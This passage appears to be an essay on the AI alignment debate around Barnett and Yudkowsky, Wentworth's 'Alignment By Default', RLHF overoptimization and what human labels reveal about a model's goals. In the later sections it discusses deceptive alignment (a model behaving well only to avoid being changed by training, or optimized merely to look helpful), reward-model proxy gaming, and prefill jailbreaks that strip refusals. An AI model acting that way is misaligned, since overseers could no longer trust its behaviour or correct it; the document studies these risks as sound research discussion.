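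Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and they don't know how to put anything there reliably. In his view, better prediction helps with this about as much as better ball bearings help with building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never claimed MIRI expected prediction to be hard, and much of the discussion consists of the two sides correcting each other's summaries.

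Documents from before GPT-4 partly support both sides. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, warns that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. So the distinction between knowing the intended goals and caring about them predates GPT-4. But the same passage calls it implausible to write out people's intentions for a machine, which supports Barnett's claim that specification was considered one of the difficulties. The agenda proposed having the machine learn those intentions from data, and RLHF is one way to do that.

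Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had already conceded that he and Yudkowsky failed to predict that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general. He doesn't think this makes alignment much easier. Replying under Barnett's post, he asked how, concretely, good language ability would help people handle a superintelligence. One commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read.

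Another commenter summarized Barnett's case as a short program that just asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonable. One objection was that a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. A third person replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can share everything the system knows about its situation.

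RLHF already runs something like the short program, since a reward model built from a language model scores every answer. The results suggest that the reward model is much better than a stranger on the phone, but that it stops working if the policy optimizes too hard against it. Soares said in the same discussion that the difficulty lies in finding goals that stay good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can, and that people's verdicts on ordinary dilemmas don't contain this information. Overoptimization in small models is modest evidence for his view, because it shows that a function can agree with people about ordinary answers and be badly wrong about the extreme ones that a search finds.

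### Wentworth's case for noisy labels

Three years before this dispute, John Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether feedback might simply select values that a network had learned in pretraining. He wrote that a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but that nobody could say where. Networks trained to predict seem different, because they often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction in their activity. This is probably because they need only a compact summary of a tree to predict anything at a distance from it. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that many such systems would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

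Feedback would then have to pick out that representation. Raters' choices are only a proxy for what people value, so a network that fits them perfectly also learns the raters' mistakes. Wentworth makes the unusual suggestion that poor data might help. If the labels are too noisy to reveal exactly how raters go wrong, the easiest way for the network to fit them may be to use the concept of human values it already has.

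A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose one rule scores answers by real quality and another by what raters tend to pick. The rules agree on 99% of pairs. On the rest, raters follow the second rule 75% of the time, and each rule predicts its own favourite with 75% confidence. A label on one of those pairs then gives on average

$$0.75\log_2 3 - 0.25\log_2 3 \approx 0.79$$

bits of evidence for the second rule. Suppose also that real quality is the simpler rule for a pretrained network by 20 bits, where each bit of simplicity doubles a rule's starting odds.

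| Comparisons | Evidence for "what raters pick" | Rule the network should favour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 bits | Real quality, by 16 bits |
| 2,500 | 20 bits | Neither |
| 5,000 | 40 bits | What raters pick, by 20 bits |

Here, extra labels make the result worse, but there must still be enough to rule out all the unrelated rules. The number of labels therefore has both a minimum and a maximum, and Wentworth warns that there may be no number that satisfies both.

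Whether it exists depends on the 20-bit head start. A commenter under Barnett's post argued that the intended goal's simplicity matters only relative to that of its rivals. As a network's knowledge of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to describe, including the wrong ones. If better pretraining shortens the descriptions of both rules by 100 bits, fewer labels are needed to find one of them, but the odds between them stay the same. If "what raters pick" was simpler from the start, no number of these labels will make real quality the likelier rule. The small number of labels that RLHF needs is therefore evidence that the descriptions are short, but it doesn't show which one is shorter.

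The limited evidence on that question isn't encouraging. Reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes first learned the simplest rule, favoring longer answers, which was a crude substitute for quality. They learned subtler preferences only with more data.

Wentworth gave the second step only a 10–20% chance of working even if the first did. He put the whole route's chance of working at about 10% in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a system optimized to look as if it does what people want. Such a chatbot would also seem helpful, so the success of chatbots doesn't settle whether his odds were right. But the essay is good evidence, independent of anyone's memory, that somebody had proposed the pretraining explanation before it became obvious.

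### What labels can reveal about a goal

When a few thousand comparisons are enough to make a model helpful, the model must already have been able to represent something close to helpfulness, and training connected that representation to its behaviour. Most of what the model now aims at, if it aims at anything, therefore didn't come from the raters. A few kilobytes of judgments can't specify a whole morality of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. The rest has to come from pretraining and the biases of the training algorithm, and nobody has checked what they supplied.

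Human labels can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same answers on every prompt people have judged. A model that wants to help and a model that wants approval will mostly give the same answers. So will a model that has some unrelated long-term aim and behaves well because it expects that training would otherwise change it. Christiano calls the likelihood of this last case a completely open empirical question. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

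Ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 5,000 tests, that bound is 0.06%, or up to about 600 failures in a million conversations. It also applies only to situations like the ones tested. Christiano lists failures that are rare relative to the size of the fine-tuning data among the problems he would most like people to work on.

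Some people in the discussion of Barnett's post rejected the idea that models predict human preferences without having any themselves. One asked what anyone knows about a network's inner motives that could justify such confidence. The same question applies to confident claims that a model does care. Schulman was similarly cautious about truthfulness. He thinks language models represent to some extent whether a statement is true, and that reinforcement learning could get them to aim at true statements. But he said it would be hard to tell whether a model is really trying to do that.

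One commenter was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences and their own guardrails, but questioned whether that caring is robust. It would have to survive much stronger optimization, generalize as intended and not compete with other aims. The commenter would change their mind if users couldn't talk a model out of its guardrails, even with no separate filter on its input or output. Models whose refusals disappear when a user supplies the first few words of an answer fail that test.
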